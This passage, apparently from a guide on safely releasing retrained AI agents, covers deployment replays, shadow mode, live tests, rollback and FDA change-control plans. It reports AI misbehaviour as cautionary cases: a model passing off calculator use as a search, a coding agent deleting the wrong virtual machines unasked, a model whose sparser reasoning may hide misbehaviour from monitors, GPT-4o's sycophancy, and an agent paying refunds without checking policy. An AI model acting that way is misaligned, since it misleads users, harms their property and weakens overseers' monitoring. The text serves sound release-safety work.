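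Replays did less well against a forecast of no change. For GPT-5.4, they came closer to the real rate on 11 of the 20 behaviours and were no better overall. Among the behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, they came closer on eight of 11. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on the ones that do.

The largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer estimate.

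Williams and colleagues looked for the source of such errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The model and the conversations were the same, so any large gap between replayed and real rates had to come from the replay software. The software caused most of the largest errors, and without those the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The refund shop can run the same check by replaying the old version on tickets that version handled before trusting a replay of the new one.

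OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives later results for this check. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI had changed its method so much that it could not fairly compare its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. A developer who improves a forecasting method should keep running the old one for another release.

#### Replaying an agent's work

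Replaying an agent's episodes also requires realistic tool results. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding episodes from OpenAI staff and had a language model imitate the tools. At first, a second model asked to pick the real episode from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the imitating model the original episode, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services, and the figure rose to 49.5%. Random guessing would give 50%.

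The method predicted that the coding agent GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions users would strongly object to, and OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when its staff used the model. In one case, the agent couldn't find three virtual machines a user had told it to delete, so it ran destructive clean-up commands on three others without asking. The match between the predicted and observed rises is better evidence for replays of agents than the judge's guesses are, although it comes from one company's internal use.

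OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the next model, Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning, so if the monitor relied on that reasoning, part of the drop could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

Models are also less likely to recognise a replay as a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, while it classified nearly all traditional test episodes as tests. Replays can still miss very rare faults. OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one message in 200,000, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations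 has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

### Running beside the old version

In the next stage, often called shadow mode, the shop sends every live ticket to both versions. The old one answers the customer, while the software records the new one's payments and messages without making or sending them. This roughly doubles model costs, but a week covers about 2,300 current tickets, including weekend traffic. The shop might find, for example, that the new version calls the courier's tracking service so often that the service starts to reject its requests.

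Some lookups have effects, such as an identity check that texts the customer a code, so the shop has to block those too. As with saved tickets, the comparison stops being realistic once the two versions act differently.

The shop must keep these episodes out of its success filter. If the old version's refund closes a ticket, the seven-day rule would count the new version's reply as a success, even though nobody received it.

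### Serving a small share of customers

The new version now handles all tickets from a random 5% of customers, and the old version handles the rest. Both have to run at the same time, because anyone comparing the new version's results with last month's could mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new version. Williams and colleagues found that rates of bad behaviour typically varied more during one model's release than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of that.

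Each customer now gets only one version, so the shop can't pair results by ticket. If *p* is the share of tickets that pass the seven-day rule, the smallest difference it can detect with 80% power is about

$$f \approx 2.8\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}}\right)}$$

With *p* at 72.5%, giving the new version to 5% of customers for a month yields 500 tickets, enough to detect a difference of at least 5.7 percentage points. Splitting customers evenly between the two versions would lower that threshold to 2.5 points. Live tests are less sensitive than a paired replay, but only they include customers' reactions.

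Giving the new version only a small share of tickets mainly limits the damage from rare faults. If it pays the wrong person on one ticket in 1,000, the shop has a 39% chance of seeing this at least once in 500 tickets. At full release, the same fault would cause about ten wrong payments a month.

The last tickets of the month need another week before the seven-day rule can label them, which makes five weeks in total. A shop that retrains every month would start the next round before it had judged the previous one, so it has to retrain less often or accept weaker evidence. A company that releases every few hours, as Cursor does, can use only signals that arrive within hours.

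After full release, the shop can keep a small group of customers on the old version for a few months to detect slower changes. This won't detect every change, because news that the shop pays without checking would reach customers in both groups.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, went through offline tests, expert review and a small live test, but still made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

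The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated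 tests and A/B tests over the testers.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem from user feedback and internal signals. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people during the two days OpenAI needed to recognise the problem.

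Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also promised sycophancy tests, an early trial for volunteers and fuller notes on small updates. In the first account, it said it would also give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training. Neither account includes results from these commitments.

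### When the live measure is also the training signal

Suppose a user's rating *m* depends on an answer's quality *q* and on how agreeable it is, *a*. The change from one version to the next is then

$$\Delta m = \Delta q + \Delta a$$

Training on ratings raises *m*, and it can do so through *a* alone, even while *q* falls. If the developer then runs a live test and measures *m*, the new version will score higher, even if ratings were the wrong goal.

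OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they only partly overlapped with the new reward. But all these measures favour answers that people enjoy at the time.

If the refund shop judges a release by the seven-day rule, it is using the same rule that selected its training episodes. In the earlier example, the pass rate rose every round while the agent mostly stopped reading the policy. A large enough live test using that rule would have favoured each new version over the one before.

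The shop therefore needs at least one live measure that isn't used to choose training episodes. Staff could check 300 random live episodes a month against the policy, or the shop could track payment disputes and what the warehouse finds in returned parcels. Cursor monitored how often Composer edited code, and so noticed that the model was asking too many questions.

User reactions can still help staff decide which conversations to check. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using language models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and then to look for anything the model did wrong. OpenAI does not train the model to improve the user's mood. If the refund shop started selecting training episodes by the results of its staff checks, those checks would no longer be independent, and the shop would need another measure.

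### Deciding when to stop

The shop should write its stopping rule before release, as it does with its test limits. Suppose the old version wrongly pays 1% of claims, or about five in 500 tickets. The shop could roll back if the new version makes 11 wrong payments in its first 500 tickets. An agent no worse than the old one would reach 11 about 1% of the time, while one that made three times as many wrong payments would reach it about 88% of the time.

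This count can only go up, so staff can check it every day without causing extra false alarms. If they ran a significance test at each check instead, ten evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time.

For some faults, such as giving a customer's address to someone else, the shop should stop the agent after the first confirmed case. The person on duty needs the authority to do this without waiting for a meeting.

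### What a rollback needs

The shop can restore the previous version quickly only if it has kept a complete copy, including the weights, as it does for the baseline. Running the old weights with a new prompt creates an untested combination. If a provider hosts the model, the shop also needs to know how long the old version will remain available.

The shop also has to roll back the agent's stored notes. If the faulty version wrote "customers are happier when refunds are immediate" in a shared memory, the restored version would read it when handling the next ticket. Restoring the software doesn't recover money, so the shop needs a list of every payment the faulty version made. Until the rollback is complete, it can switch off the payment tool and send refunds to staff, as OpenAI used a prompt change to reduce the harm while it prepared the full rollback.

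#### Tracing a fault through earlier versions

The previous version may already have a milder form of the same fault. Suppose the shop notices in December that its agent pays claims without looking up the order. If the habit began in October's version, whose episodes were used to train November's, going back to November's version won't remove it. Staff should write a test for the fault and run it on saved versions until they find one without the habit.

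They also need a record that links episodes to versions. For each episode, it should list the version, prompt and tools that produced it. For each training run, it should list the starting weights, episodes, filter and training settings. If a version is faulty, the record then shows which others started from it or trained on its episodes, and so may also be faulty.

#### Keeping the faulty version's episodes out

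After a rollback, the faulty version's episodes are still in the log, and they may pass the success filter at a higher rate than the old version's. Suppose a version that refunds everyone immediately handled all tickets for ten days of a 30-day month, producing 3,333 of the month's 10,000 episodes. If 95% of its episodes and 72.5% of the old version's pass the filter, the training set would contain 3,167 episodes from the faulty version and 4,833 from the old one. The faulty version would then supply 40% of the next round's training data, although it handled only a third of the tickets.

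The shop should quarantine all of these episodes, including those that look correct. In the experiments by Dang and colleagues, a deletion habit passed to new models through plans that contained no deletions, so removing only the visibly bad episodes may not be enough. The shop can still use the quarantined episodes as regression tests and to find customers whose cases need correcting. It can also have the restored version answer the customers' original requests in the test environment.

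The shop has to quarantine the episodes as soon as it suspects a fault, before it knows the cause. If a training run that includes them has already started, the shop should stop it or treat the resulting version as suspect.

### The FDA's plans for repeated retraining

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a scheme for approving repeated changes to AI-based medical devices in advance. A device's maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a significant change. Under the scheme, the maker's first application includes a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without another application.

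The plan lists the permitted changes and explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It sets the test limits in advance and assesses the risks of each change and of the changes combined. The maker can't use the plan to release a version that fails the tests, and the device must keep its original intended use.

Congress wrote the scheme into law in December 2022. The FDA published final guidance for AI-based devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a maker can rely on an authorised plan only for changes that follow that plan.

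The refund shop could write a similar plan. The plan might allow monthly retraining on reviewed episodes, with named tests and limits, but require a fresh review before the agent gets a new payment tool or a higher refund limit.

Such a plan works best for a device with a narrow task, such as measuring a tumour on a scan, where the maker can compare each version with expert measurements. An agent can combine its tools in many ways, and a plan for intended changes won't necessarily include a test for drift. Someone would have to foresee, for instance, that training on ordinary refunds could make the agent more willing to disclose an address. A shop that rents its model also can't promise that the provider will leave it unchanged. The refund shop would also be approving its own plan, whereas the FDA reviews a device maker's.
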